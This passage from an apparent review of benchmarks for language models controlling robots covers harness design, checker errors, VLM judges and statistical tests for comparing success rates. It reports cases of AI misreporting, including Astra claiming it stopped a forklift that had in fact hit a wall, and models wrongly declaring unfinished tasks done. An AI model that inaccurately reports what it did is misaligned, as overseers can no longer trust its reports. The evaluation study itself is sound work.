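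Every model did badly at TwinFlipper when it controlled the flippers directly. This fits the idea that familiarity helps on the older exercises, but doesn't establish it, because TwinFlipper is also chaotic and may be harder than a pendulum. A cleaner test would alter a familiar task so that the remembered solution fails while the difficulty stays the same. The game's novelty also fades, because later models can train on what is published about it. BuilderBench is meant to avoid this problem by drawing on a space of possible structures too large to memorise. But it lists only a little over 50 tasks, and Ghugare and colleagues expect that solutions based on memorisation might eventually saturate its leaderboard.

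LIBERO has a related fault, which affects trained policies more than language models. Each of its tasks has 50 fixed starting arrangements, so a policy trained on demonstrations of the same tasks can do well by repeating movements that suit those arrangements. Du and colleagues note that trained policies often do much worse on suites such as LIBERO-Plus, which make changes such as shifting the camera or rearranging objects. The policies could have partly memorised the layouts, although they might also just cope badly with a new camera angle.

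*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes the scene in the middle of the task. Each case has two runs with identical actions up to a certain moment. One run then continues as normal, while the other has a change such as different scene geometry, different clutter or a different path for the arm. The difference between the two runs measures how well the policy adapts, which an ordinary success rate can't show.

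A language model that wasn't trained on LIBERO demonstrations can't have memorised the movements in this way, so comparing it with trained policies on plain LIBERO favours the policies. The model may well have seen LIBERO's public code and task descriptions, though, and outsiders have no good way to check.

LIBERO also has no rules about what a tester may tell a language model or let it do. LIBERO results therefore range from under 6 percent in Embody's direct-control tests to 85 percent of tasks for FAEA, which had exact object positions. Espinola and colleagues put eight pieces of general advice in the prompt. One was to lift an object a few centimetres after closing the gripper and check in both cameras that it had moved with the gripper, and another was to change approach after failing twice. The advice is sensible, but they didn't measure how it affected the scores. Another tester could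 leave it out and still report a score on LIBERO-10.

Benchmarks even define success differently. LIBERO checks the task's conditions after every small step of the arm and counts the episode as a success as soon as they hold. BuilderBench requires the blocks to stay in place. RoboWorld scores the scene only after the model has finished, and its conditions can be strict. One wine-pouring task requires between 135 and 165 millilitres in the glass, no spills or drips, and the bottle standing on its coaster again. A model that met these conditions and then knocked the glass over would fail, whereas a checker like LIBERO's would already have recorded a success.

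The checks can also be wrong, which is hard to notice from a success rate alone. While building RoboWorld, Aggarwal and Welleck had other AI agents audit each task. The agents found a football check that counted goals just inside the post as misses, and a barcode-scanning check that scored an untouched shelf higher than a partly scanned one.

### Six scores for one model

Astra's results show how these faults combine. The table gives its success rate on six benchmarks, all from autumn 2026. Du and colleagues ran the LIBERO-MAX and Meta-World+ episodes themselves, and took the RoboDojo and StationeryBench episodes from logs that other teams released. StationeryBench consists of desk tasks for a real two-armed robot.

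| Benchmark | Success rate | Episodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MAX | 98% | 64 | Simulated; Astra states an intention with every move |
| Meta-World+ | 98% | 50 | Simulated; same requirement |
| LIBERO-10 | 44% | 100 | Simulated; high reasoning effort, eight hints, at most 80 replies |
| RoboDojo | 22% | 2,100 | Simulated; direct end-effector control |
| StationeryBench | 7% | 100 | Real robot |
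| RoboWorld test tasks | 0% | 25 | Simulated; extra-high effort, up to three hours, Astra can write code |

Chance can't explain a spread this wide, but it does matter for the lowest scores in the table. The RoboWorld percentages are consistent with one attempt per task. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail 25 attempts in a row about 7 percent of the time.

The choice of tasks clearly explains much of the difference in success rates. On LIBERO-10, Astra succeeded in 28 of 30 episodes (93 percent) on the three tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket, and in 16 of 70 (23 percent) on the other seven. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the Meta-World+ and RoboDojo results, even though the harness stayed the same and only the tasks changed. Within RoboDojo, Zhang and colleagues recorded success rates from 4 percent on precision tasks to 39 percent on memory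 tasks.

The harness can make just as large a difference. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports Astra's results on the same RoboDojo tasks through another interface, PyRUA-Lean. The Galbot Team also ran some of these tasks under direct control in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. The table shows four of the tasks common to all three sets of results.

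| RoboDojo task | Direct control, public leaderboard | Direct control, Galbot Team | PyRUA-Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify objects | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Classify objects by language | 30% | 40% | 92% |
| Imitate a sorting sequence | 36% | 0% | 98% |
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 40% | 86% |

The Galbot Team ran only five episodes per task, so the differences between the two direct-control columns could be luck, but the gains with PyRUA-Lean are too large for that. On a task of stacking blocks according to a written instruction, PyRUA-Lean raised Astra's success rate from 40 to 100 percent. Astra already had the best score on the leaderboard under direct control on every task in this comparison, so the gain on the rest of RoboDojo may be different. Even so, the gains show that 22 percent is Astra's result with one particular interface, not a measure of what it can do on RoboDojo.

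Astra's success rate on RoboLab also varied widely. It succeeded in 98 percent of episodes on the Galbot Team's ten RoboLab tasks and in 52 percent of the 56 RoboLab episodes in Du and colleagues' collection. In the Embo-Harness tests, its success rate on RoboLab tasks ranged from 22 to 90 percent, depending on factors such as the length of each command and the size of the images.

The gap between LIBERO-MAX and LIBERO-10 is the most puzzling. LIBERO-MAX adds changes partway through a task, which should make it harder, but Astra's success rate there was more than twice as high. The requirement to state an intention probably isn't the reason. Du and colleagues compared runs with and without it on 76 tasks from another collection, and Astra succeeded in 42 either way. Astra received the eight hints on LIBERO-10, where it scored lower, so they could explain the gap only if they lowered performance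 or if the LIBERO-MAX prompt contained better hints.

Persistence is a more promising explanation. Astra made about 100 moves per episode on LIBERO-MAX, and about 49 replies per episode on LIBERO-10. At least one move failed in 31 of the LIBERO-MAX episodes, but Astra still completed 30 of those 31. Most of the failed moves stopped short of the target, which was also a common problem on LIBERO-10. However, the cap of 80 replies can't have held Astra back much on LIBERO-10, because at most three of its 56 failures came from running out of replies or money. In the rest, it either stopped on its own or reached the limit on the arm's small steps. The two sets of episodes may also differ considerably in difficulty, as the basket results show tasks can even within LIBERO-10. Settling this would require running the same LIBERO tasks in both harnesses.

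StationeryBench is even harder to interpret. Astra made only about 15 moves per episode and recovered from 32 percent of its failed moves, compared with all of them on LIBERO-MAX. It might have done better with longer episodes, but StationeryBench also has different tasks, a different robot and real physics. Because all of these changed at once, the 7 percent is a fair measure of how Astra did on those desk tasks but not of how much success a model loses in moving from simulation to hardware.

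The zero on RoboWorld is the easiest result to explain. Astra had three hours per task, the highest reasoning effort of any run in the table, and permission to write its own tools. These conditions were more generous than those on RoboDojo. In the same harness, Astra also succeeded on 24 percent of an easier set of 25 RoboWorld tasks. The zero therefore comes mainly from the difficulty of the tasks, though some of them may be close to impossible.

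### Attempts at a common standard

No benchmark is standard partly for practical reasons. According to *Static and Plugged* (2025), many benchmarks need tens of gigabytes of scene data and simulators that are hard to install. Isaac Sim, a popular simulator from Nvidia, requires an Nvidia RTX graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory. A team with a working simulator has a good reason to stay with it, even if other teams use different ones.

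Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that evaluates robots, blames the lack of independent testers. It says laboratories evaluate their own systems, so nobody knows how good anyone else's are. Robocurve has an interest in saying this because it offers independent testing itself, but the results above support the complaint. Its open-source framework, Inspect Robots, provides the loop that connects a model to a robot or a simulator. Robocurve also maintains WorldEvals, a catalogue of benchmarks for physical AI, which Du and colleagues cite as their source for StationeryBench.

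Scores from the same framework may not be comparable, because each team makes choices that can affect them. Espinola and colleagues built their LIBERO-10 harness on Inspect Robots, but they still had to write their own description of the robot, choose the image size, decide how much history to keep and add the eight hints.

Embodied First Exam is an open harness that gives coding agents access to hundreds of simulated tasks from existing suites. It checks the outcome independently of what the agent reports, which is sensible because those reports can be wrong. In RoboWorld, Astra once reported that it had stopped a forklift with the brake when the truck had reversed into a wall. Embodied First Exam also publishes its official runs, so Du and colleagues had to run only one side of the comparison when they tested the effect of stated intentions on 76 tasks. Probably the best argument for a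 common standard is that a researcher can change one thing and compare the result with an existing baseline.

RoboColiseum holds more constant than the others. Huang and colleagues ran all four models through the same harness, with the same observations, feedback and scoring rules, on four tracks: instruction following, spatial reasoning, general manipulation and robustness. All four models had the same profile, with general manipulation their weakest track. That would be unlikely if the scores were mostly noise, but the shared harness could partly explain it. They also removed parts of the harness to see what each contributed, but only with Astra, so nobody knows whether the other three models depend on the same parts.

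Berman and colleagues used one fixed prompt template for each interface in Embody and didn't adjust it for individual models. When they published the results in July 2026, they promised to release the code, the command for every experiment and a description of the scoring. If they do, Embody will be the only one of these projects to cover everything from motor torques to pretrained gaits. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which is separate from the similarly named RoboColiseum, plans standard protocols for tests on physical robots.

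### What a standard would have to fix

For two scores to be comparable, a standard would have to specify at least the following:

- The tasks and their starting arrangements, with some kept secret so that models can't train on them, and evidence that each task is possible.
- The robot, the simulator and its version, and whether the clock stops while the model thinks.
- The format and length of each command, and whether the model may write code, use inverse kinematics or call ready-made skills.
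- What the model can see, including the size of the images, the number of cameras, depth readings and any privileged state.
- The complete prompt, with all hints and demonstrations, and how much of the earlier episode stays in it.
- The limits on replies, robot steps, time and money, and whether the model can start again after a failure.
- The test for success and the moment at which it applies.
- The exact model, its reasoning setting and the company that serves it.

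The last item caused problems for Berman and colleagues twice. They had to avoid one provider of OpenAI's models because it capped requests at 50 images without warning. They also had to use a single provider for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, because others were serving versions with lower numerical precision. In both cases, a different provider might have changed the model's performance under the same model name.

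A good argument against standardizing all this is that any interface suits some models better than others, so a standard one would partly decide which models score best. In Embody's navigation tests, replacing the forward camera with one that followed behind the robot lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points out of 100 and raised Claude Mythos Preview's by 10.7. Making the camera behind the robot the standard would have widened the gap between the two models by about 14 points. An interface designed around the models of 2026 may also hold back later ones that could use, for example, larger images or more freedom to write their own tools.

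RoboWorld runs each model in its own company's coding software, Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for Claude, so that each model has tools built for it. But this tests the model and software together, so a better score could come from either one.

The objection holds for any single interface, but instead of leaving the interface open, a benchmark could specify several in full, require a score for each, and add an open category in which testers may do what they like as long as they publish it. The scores should not be averaged into one number. In Embody, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have about the same navigation average, but Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn and 12 points lower (3 percent against 15) at finding a way around invisible walls.

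## Running the episodes and scoring them

Once the tasks are chosen, the tester runs the episodes and decides which ones succeeded. Espinola and colleagues published the whole protocol of their October 2026 LIBERO-10 study, including the exact prompt, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish.

### One protocol from start to finish

The study tested six models at three effort levels each. For every combination of model and effort level, it ran ten tasks from each of the first ten of LIBERO's 50 starting arrangements, making 100 episodes per combination and 1,800 in all.

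The model must use exactly one of three tools per reply: "move_to" sends the end effector to a target, "done" declares the task finished, and "give_up" declares it impossible. Both "done" and "give_up" end the episode immediately without moving the robot, and both require the model to write down what it wishes it had known at the start. No later episode receives these notes, so every episode stays zero-shot.

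The harness runs each episode as follows:

1. Reset the scene, let the objects settle for ten steps with the gripper open, and set the step counter to zero.
2. Send the model the prompt, the instruction, the full text record of the episode, the current robot state (twelve numbers) and the pictures from the two most recent observations. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends all of this each time.
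3. Receive one tool call. If it is "done" or "give_up", record a failure and stop.
4. If it is "move_to", divide the straight line to the target into small steps.
5. Carry out one small step, then run LIBERO's success check on the simulator's exact state. If the task's conditions hold, record a success and stop, even in the middle of a move. If this was step 900, record a failure and stop.
6. When the move ends, add the call, its number of steps and the new observation to the record, and return to step 2. If the model has used its 80 calls, or the next call would exceed the episode's spending cap, record a failure instead.

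At twenty steps a second, 900 steps take 45 seconds of simulated time. Moves average about eleven steps, so 80 moves take about 880 steps. A model therefore reaches the step limit first if its moves are long, and the call limit first if they are short.

The step limit doesn't seem too tight. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports that a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO succeeded in 87 of 100 episodes from the same ten starting arrangements, with at most 600 steps each. With 13 failures, it can have failed all ten episodes of at most one task. It therefore solved at least one of the two tasks that the language models never solved, so that task is possible for this arm under this kind of check.

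In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 put ketchup in the basket instead of the soup. The checker never detected both the soup and the tomato sauce there, so the harness kept prompting Opus for another call until it called "done", and then recorded a failure. If Opus had put the soup in, the checker would have ended the episode during that move, without Opus having to decide whether it was finished.

A "done" call always counts as a failure here because the harness prompts the model for another call only when the checker has just found the task incomplete, and "done" changes nothing in the scene. Espinola and colleagues keep the tool because a model that treats the task as finished would otherwise have to keep moving things. The number of "done" calls measures how often a model treats an unfinished task as finished.

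| How the episode ended | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 400 | 22% |
| The model gave up | 681 | 38% |
| The model wrongly declared the task finished | 287 | 16% |
| The arm reached 900 steps | 195 | 11% |
| The harness or the provider cut the episode off | 237 | 13% |

The study has no count of correct declarations of success to compare with the 287 incorrect ones, because the checker ends every successful episode before the model can make one. So it can show that a model stopped too early, but not that the model can recognise success.

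Episodes most often ended with the model giving up. This was sometimes reasonable, as when Opus 5.5 gave up after knocking the basket onto its side, but a model can also give up while the task is still possible. At low effort, the small GPT-6 Luna averaged fewer than nine calls per episode and never reached the call or spending limits, so it almost certainly ended nearly all of its episodes itself.

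The last row is harder to interpret because it combines episodes stopped by the 80-call limit, the spending cap, the provider's limit on output length, and API errors. Gemini-4 Argon accounts for 129 of the 237 episodes in that row. At medium effort, it succeeded in 38 of 100 episodes, and 50 of the other 62 were cut off. Higher limits might have raised its score more than other models' scores.

Other protocols treat the end of an episode differently. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) also counts premature declarations and simulator errors as failures. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule. The robot has to press a physical SUBMIT button, which freezes the scene for scoring, and an episode without a press fails. In each of the ten tasks, the robot first has to find something out, such as what is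 written under a mug. The best of six leading models succeeded in 24 percent of episodes, and the models often committed to an answer before they had seen the evidence. RoboQuest's rule is closer to real use, because a robot in a kitchen has no checker to stop it at the right moment.

### Moves that fall short

Every failure in the table counts against the model, but the software that moves the arm contributed to some of them. The arm covered only about two thirds of the commanded distance on average, and 21 to 36 percent of moves covered less than half. Espinola and colleagues measured the shortfall by comparing each target with the arm's position at the next turn.

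When a grasp misses because the arm stopped short of its target, it looks like poor spatial judgment. The shortfall probably has several causes. The harness sends the small steps at a fixed rate whether or not the arm has kept up, objects can block the arm, and some positions are hard to reach. After one failure, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that low forward reaches had tilted the wrist instead of getting the hand to the target.

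Although the controller is mainly responsible for the initial shortfall, the model is at fault if it closes the gripper as if the arm had arrived. The prompt instructed models to check where the arm had arrived, and the next observation gave its actual position, so a model could detect the gap and repeat the command.

Noticing incomplete moves evidently wasn't enough to do well. Claude Opus 5 mentioned them in 91 percent of its notes on failed episodes and Gemini-4 Argon in 16 percent, yet Gemini was among the best models in the study and Opus 5 among the worst. But the models wrote these notes at the end, when it was too late to use them.

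A good test would be to rerun the same episodes with a controller that keeps moving until the arm arrives or gets stuck. If success rates rose a lot, the original scores would partly reflect the controller.

### Errors in the success check

The success check is a short program, and it can wrongly accept or reject an episode. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an episode a "phantom success" if the checker accepts it although the robot didn't do what the instruction asked, and a "silent failure" if the checker rejects it although the robot did. Testing the checker on a scripted expert doesn't reveal many of these errors, because the expert always completes the task in the intended way.

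Song and colleagues had a language model read each task's instruction and checker code and guess situations where the two would conflict. The model then built those situations in the simulator and ran the unmodified checker. A separate model, which never saw the code, judged from pictures whether the robot had done the task. Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, this method found 61 defects, 40 of them phantom successes and 21 silent failures.

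In one task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The checker counted the task as complete while the gripper was still holding a computer mouse 21 centimetres above the stand, because the code checked the command to open the gripper, not the position of the fingers. Another checker accepted a stack of three blocks that was already toppling, because the episode ended as soon as the success conditions held. LIBERO, which wasn't one of the three benchmarks, also ends episodes this way.

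When Song and colleagues repaired the defects and rescored episodes by trained policies, up to 9.1 percent of a policy's verdicts changed. A change of that size can't explain the difference between GPT-6 Astra's 22 percent success rate on RoboDojo and its 98 percent on another benchmark, but it is larger than many of the gaps between models. RoboDojo had nine silent failures and three phantom successes, so its scores may be a little too low. The count of 61 depends on how a model interpreted pictures, but anyone can rerun the situations to check it.

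Silent failures may affect language models more than trained policies. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an analysis of 413 failed episodes by one strong agent on three benchmarks. In almost a quarter of them, the checker either required something the instruction didn't mention (79 episodes) or contradicted the instruction (19). A policy trained on successful demonstrations can learn an unstated requirement, such as where on the table a bottle should end up, but a zero-shot model has only the instruction.

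LIBERO's check for whether one object is inside another has had the opposite problem, counting some failures as successes. According to the same survey, a later version of the benchmark, LIBERO-X, replaced the check with one that removes these false positives. The language models did best at putting groceries in a basket, which is a task of this kind, so some of those successes may be false positives.

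### Partial credit

Even a correct success check gives the same result for an arm that never reached the can and one that dropped it beside the basket. A progress score distinguishes these failures by giving credit for stages of the task. In Embody, progress scores showed that newer models got further before failing, although they rarely finished a task.

However, the tester decides how much credit each stage gets. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports a "success rate" that, as the paper notes, is actually a progress score. In its page-turning task, turning exactly one page earns 1.0 and turning several earns 0.7. A robot that turned several pages every time would never succeed, but its reported success rate would be 70 percent.

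*τ₀-VLA* (2026) gives full credit for a stage completed on the first try and half credit for one completed after a failed try. This scoring is sensible if retries waste time or damage things, but it penalises models that work by trying, looking and correcting.

A progress score can be lower than the success rate. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Claude Fable completed every task in one set but got 80 percent on the auxiliary score, because the records lacked evidence for some intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues report success and progress separately in RoboQuest, which is better than reporting either number alone.

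### First attempts and best attempts

Testers also have to decide whether a model can start over. In Embody's simpler control problems, the models got several attempts, and Berman and colleagues compared the average first attempt with the average best one. On the pendulum and TwinFlipper, first attempts were about equally good across model generations, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead of later models. The later models did better than earlier ones on subsequent attempts, so comparing only first attempts would have shown almost no progress between generations. Claude Mythos Preview was a partial exception, because many of its first attempts at the pendulum were already more robust.

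Berman and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at learning from failed attempts. That is plausible, but a best-attempt score rises with the number of attempts even if the model learns nothing. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each independent try has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A model whose results vary more also gains more from counting only the best attempt. To check whether a model is learning, a tester could delete the record of earlier attempts in half the runs and see whether later attempts still improve without it.

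Which score to use depends on the consequences of failure. If the model is writing a controller in a simulator, scoring the best attempt is fair, because the user can keep the program that worked and throw away the rest. If the robot is carrying a full glass, the first attempt matters much more.

In LIBERO-10, the model can retry a grasp within an episode, but the harness never resets the scene, so an object that has rolled off the table stays on the floor.

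### Judging each move

Du and colleagues judged Astra's moves one at a time because success rates don't show how often a model needs such retries or what went wrong before them.

A single move is hard to judge without knowing its purpose. If the gripper comes down next to a block and stops, that could be a failed grasp, a badly aligned approach or the first half of a longer movement. AgentRoboCritic therefore relies on the aim that Astra states with each move, and the harness rejects any move without one. The critic, the second instance of Astra, receives that aim along with the task, the command and pictures from before and after the move. For a grasp, it also receives pictures of the lift that follows, because closed fingers don't prove that the gripper is holding anything. The critic isn't told whether the episode succeeded.

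The critic labels each move as achieved, failed, partial or impossible to verify, and records a cause for each failed one. The table shows the main causes among 12,163 failed moves. A failure counts as recovered if a later move fixed it or got around it. In one episode, Astra couldn't grasp a ball inside a cup, so it picked up the cup.

| Cause of failure | Example | Share of failed moves | Recovered later |
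|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | The bowl stays on the table during the lift | 54% | 64% |
| Interference | The forearm knocks over a neighbouring stack | 22% | 59% |
| Alignment | A plug stops beside its socket | 16% | 36% |
| Incomplete motion | The arm doesn't finish the commanded movement | 6% | 68% |
| No effect | A scraper touches the surface but changes nothing | 2% | 30% |

Of these failures, 82 percent came from RoboDojo, so the totals mostly reflect its results. Alignment problems caused 75 percent of failures on UniVTAC and 86 percent on OpenViTac, both of which include tasks that involve fitting connectors into sockets.

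About three in five grasp failures happened as the gripper closed. It most often caught only a rim or an edge, or closed beside or above the object. One in five happened after the gripper had the object, mostly while the robot was carrying it. In another 9.5 percent, Astra went on lifting or carrying with an empty gripper. Better depth perception might prevent many of the failures at closure, but the empty-gripper cases suggest that Astra also missed evidence in its pictures.

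Astra recovered from at least one failed move in 49.8 percent of its successful episodes. In one, it closed the gripper in front of a purple block, reopened it, moved back, closed it around the block and carried it to the stack. An ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish this episode from one in which the first grasp succeeds.

Episodes without a failed move succeeded 75 percent of the time, those with one or two 40 percent, and those with three or more 13 percent. Harder tasks cause both more failed moves and more failed episodes, so these differences don't measure how much each failed move lowers the chance of success.

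The reliability of these results depends on the critic. Du and colleagues compared its labels with human labels for 400 moves. The critic matched the human labels on the outcome for 79 percent of moves. When a match also required the right cause for failed moves, the figure was 71 percent. Without the stated aim, agreement on the outcome fell to 25 percent, because the critic labeled most moves impossible to verify. Some drop was inevitable because the people had seen the stated aims, but it still shows how ambiguous a movement is without one.

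The 79 percent agreement is only 13 points above what a critic would have got by always answering "failed", because two thirds of the 400 moves were failures. The annotators later rechecked the moves on which they and the critic disagreed, and accepted the critic's answer in most cases, which raised agreement above 90 percent. But rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal moves that both judged wrongly, so the original figures are safer to use.

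Astra wrongly passed only 19 of the 264 moves that people had labelled as failures, while Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller GPT-6.1 models each passed between 71 and 81. This eases the concern that Astra would be biased when judging its own moves.

The opposite error, where the critic marks a good move as failed, may matter more. The critic labelled about a tenth of RoboDojo moves "failed" and roughly three quarters "achieved". If it wrongly failed one in twenty good moves, more than a third of the recorded failures would be false. The broad pattern of many bad grasps and very few wrong objects would probably still hold, but the exact recovery rates might be wrong.

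Judging each move can also help with the next attempt. After Astra failed a task that involved spraying a plant with water, Du and colleagues gave it two new attempts from the same starting state, both with some of the aims it had stated earlier. In one, Astra also received the critic's comments, including that the nozzle had pointed away from the plant, and it succeeded. In the other, it pulled the trigger with the bottle pointing away from the plant. This is only one pair of attempts, though.

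### Vision-language models as judges

Outside a simulator, a program can't look up every object's position, so researchers often show a recording to a vision-language model (a model that accepts images as well as text) and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

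The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved, but badly when the outcome depended on contact. On assembly tasks, such as fitting a part into a board, none scored above 0.60. Testers most need a judge in these contact-dependent cases, because the leading models now rarely pick the wrong object but often miss a grasp.

An error rate of this size can badly distort a low success rate. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 77 percent of successes and the same share of failures. If a robot succeeds in 7 percent of its episodes, as Astra did on the desk tasks in StationeryBench, the judge will pass most of those and also 23 percent of the failures, for a reported success rate of 27 percent. For a robot that succeeds in 44 percent of its episodes, the reported rate would be 47 percent, so the real gap of 37 points between the two robots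 would shrink to 20.

The errors also follow a pattern. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the best open-weight judge, and found that it tended to default to success unless something proved otherwise. Its reasoning about one failed stacking attempt included "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma described the apple as being in the bowl.

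Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Navasardyan and colleagues take this as evidence that more reasoning doesn't fix the bias. But hard cases probably cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if Gemma reasoned for longer about the same recording.

The remedies they tried helped only a little. Cropping the video to the part that mattered raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A vote among the three best judges reached 0.78. Judges that other researchers had trained to detect robot failures did worse than almost all of the general-purpose models. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, called nearly every attempt a failure. Its published accuracy was 80.6 percent, but about 80 percent of the attempts in its original test were failures.

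The general-purpose judges in FailBench date from 2024 to mid-2026, so newer ones may be better. In the results from Du and colleagues, Astra rarely marked a failed move as a success, which gives some reason for hope. But Astra was given the stated aim of each move, and the Claude and GPT-6.1 models above, given the same help, still passed more than a quarter of the failures. A tester who has to rely on such a judge should have people label a sample of episodes from the same robot and tasks, measure how often the judge wrongly passes or fails them, and correct the reported success rate for those errors.

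## Comparing models and testing whether the gap is real

Even when every verdict is correct, a success rate is only an estimate. If Espinola and colleagues ran their LIBERO-10 episodes again, GPT-6 Astra probably wouldn't succeed in exactly 44 of 100 at high effort, because a model's replies vary from run to run. Before calling one model better than another, a tester has to work out how much of the gap could be due to chance.

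### Intervals and a simple test

The usual way to show the uncertainty in a single rate is a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For success rates, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot results based on ten trials each. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of episodes and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

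[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Astra's 44 successes in 100 episodes, the interval is about 35 to 54 percent. For five successes in ten episodes, it is 24 to 76 percent, which is nearly useless. The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes.

The formula also works for a model that never succeeds. GPT-6 Luna failed all 100 of its episodes at high effort, and its interval runs from 0 to 3.7 percent. A model with a true success rate of 3 percent would fail 100 times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Luna could therefore still succeed occasionally at these tasks in this harness, but a success rate of 5 percent or more is very unlikely.

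Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 33 of 100 episodes at high effort, with an interval of 25 to 43 percent. This overlaps with Astra's interval, but overlap isn't a proper test of whether two models differ. A model with 30 successes would have a statistically significant difference from Astra, even though their intervals would also overlap.

A test of two rates gives a p-value, which is how often two equally good models would differ by at least the observed amount. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value for Astra's 11-point lead over Opus is about 0.11, so the lead isn't significant. The models may still differ, since the results are compatible with anything from Opus being 2 points better to Astra being 24 points better.

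A sample of 100 episodes per model is too small for this test. If the true gap were 11 points, the test would detect it only just over a third of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time, a common target, would take about 300 episodes per model.

Many robot experiments are much smaller. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts (83 percent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 percent), but there is still an 11 percent probability that the second policy is better. The same calculation for Astra and Opus gives between 5 and 6 percent. Espinola and colleagues report no confidence intervals or tests, which is common. Even RoboArena, which runs thousands of robot episodes across seven institutions, reports no confidence intervals, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field.

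### Matching the starting arrangements

The test above treats the two sets of 100 episodes as unrelated samples, which wastes information because Astra and Opus faced the same ten starting arrangements of each of the same ten tasks. Much of the variation between episodes comes from the tasks, since both models nearly always complete some of them and never complete others.

| LIBERO-10 task, high effort | Astra | Opus 5.5 |
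|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese and butter in the basket | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Soup and tomato sauce in the basket | 9 | 8 |
| Soup and cream cheese in the basket | 9 | 8 |
| Stove on, moka pot on it | 8 | 8 |
| Both moka pots on the stove | 6 | 0 |
| Bowl in the drawer, drawer closed | 2 | 0 |
| Four other tasks | 0 | 0 |

McNemar's test relies on both models having attempted the same arrangements. It counts only those where one model succeeded and the other failed. If the models are equally good, each should win about half of these, as in a series of coin tosses.

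In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with demonstrations, for example, images turned 31 of Astra's failures into successes and 48 of its successes into failures. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 7 percent of the time, so the harm could be due to chance. They also report that a text demonstration turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, a split that would almost never happen by chance.

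The published LIBERO-10 results are totals for each task, but they limit how often Astra and Opus can have disagreed, with one succeeding where the other failed. On the soup and tomato sauce task, Astra succeeded nine times and Opus eight, so they can have disagreed on at most three of the ten arrangements. Over all ten tasks, they disagreed on between 11 and 19 arrangements. Even in the case least favorable to Astra, where it won 15 of 19, the p-value is 0.02, so its lead on these tasks is statistically significant.

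Matching also reduces the number of trials needed. Detecting an 11-point gap with this much disagreement would take roughly 70 to 120 matched arrangements, compared with 300 unmatched episodes per model. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 matched pairs for a 20-point gap, but the number depends on how often the two policies disagree.

### Other tasks and other runs

Six of Astra's 11 extra successes over Opus come from one task, putting both moka pots on the stove, which Opus never did. Those six successes may all reflect the same small advantage, such as a better way of gripping the pot, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence that Astra is better at household tasks.

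To draw a conclusion about other tasks, the tester should treat each task as a single unit, which statisticians call clustering by task. One way to do this is to randomly swap the two models' results on whole tasks and count how often the gap is as large as the real one. Astra led on five tasks and tied on five. Swapping the five untied tasks gives 32 combinations, and two of them have a gap this large, so the p-value is about 0.06. With only five untied tasks, even winning all five isn't statistically significant. The tester would need to add tasks to fix this, rather than run more episodes of the same ones.

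The tests don't contradict each other, because they test different claims. Astra is very probably better than Opus 5.5 at LIBERO-10 in this harness. It is less certain that Astra would also be better at a different set of household tasks.

Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, an average of 0.75 pairs would still look significant at the 0.05 level. The Holm correction compensates by requiring the smallest of the 15 p-values to be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on. Astra's lead over Opus might not be significant after this correction. A researcher could skip the correction only if they had planned that one comparison before seeing the results.

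A similar problem arises if a tester checks the p-value after every few episodes and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05. Equal models then look different far more than 5 percent of the time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test that lets testers stop early without this problem, including when the scores give partial credit.

Finally, the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next from the same starting state. A tester who has run each case only once can't tell how much of a small gap is due to chance. This applies to most of the comparisons below.

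### Astra on RoboDojo

Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo is much clearer than its lead over Opus 5.5 on LIBERO-10. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra and GPT-5.5 for 50 episodes on each of the 42 tasks, at medium effort and with the same prompts, camera images and commands. Astra succeeded in 22.48 percent of its 2,100 episodes and GPT-5.5 in 0.88 percent, a gap so large that none of the tests above is needed to rule out chance. A third model, DeepSeek-Flash, succeeded in 1.92 percent of 420 episodes.

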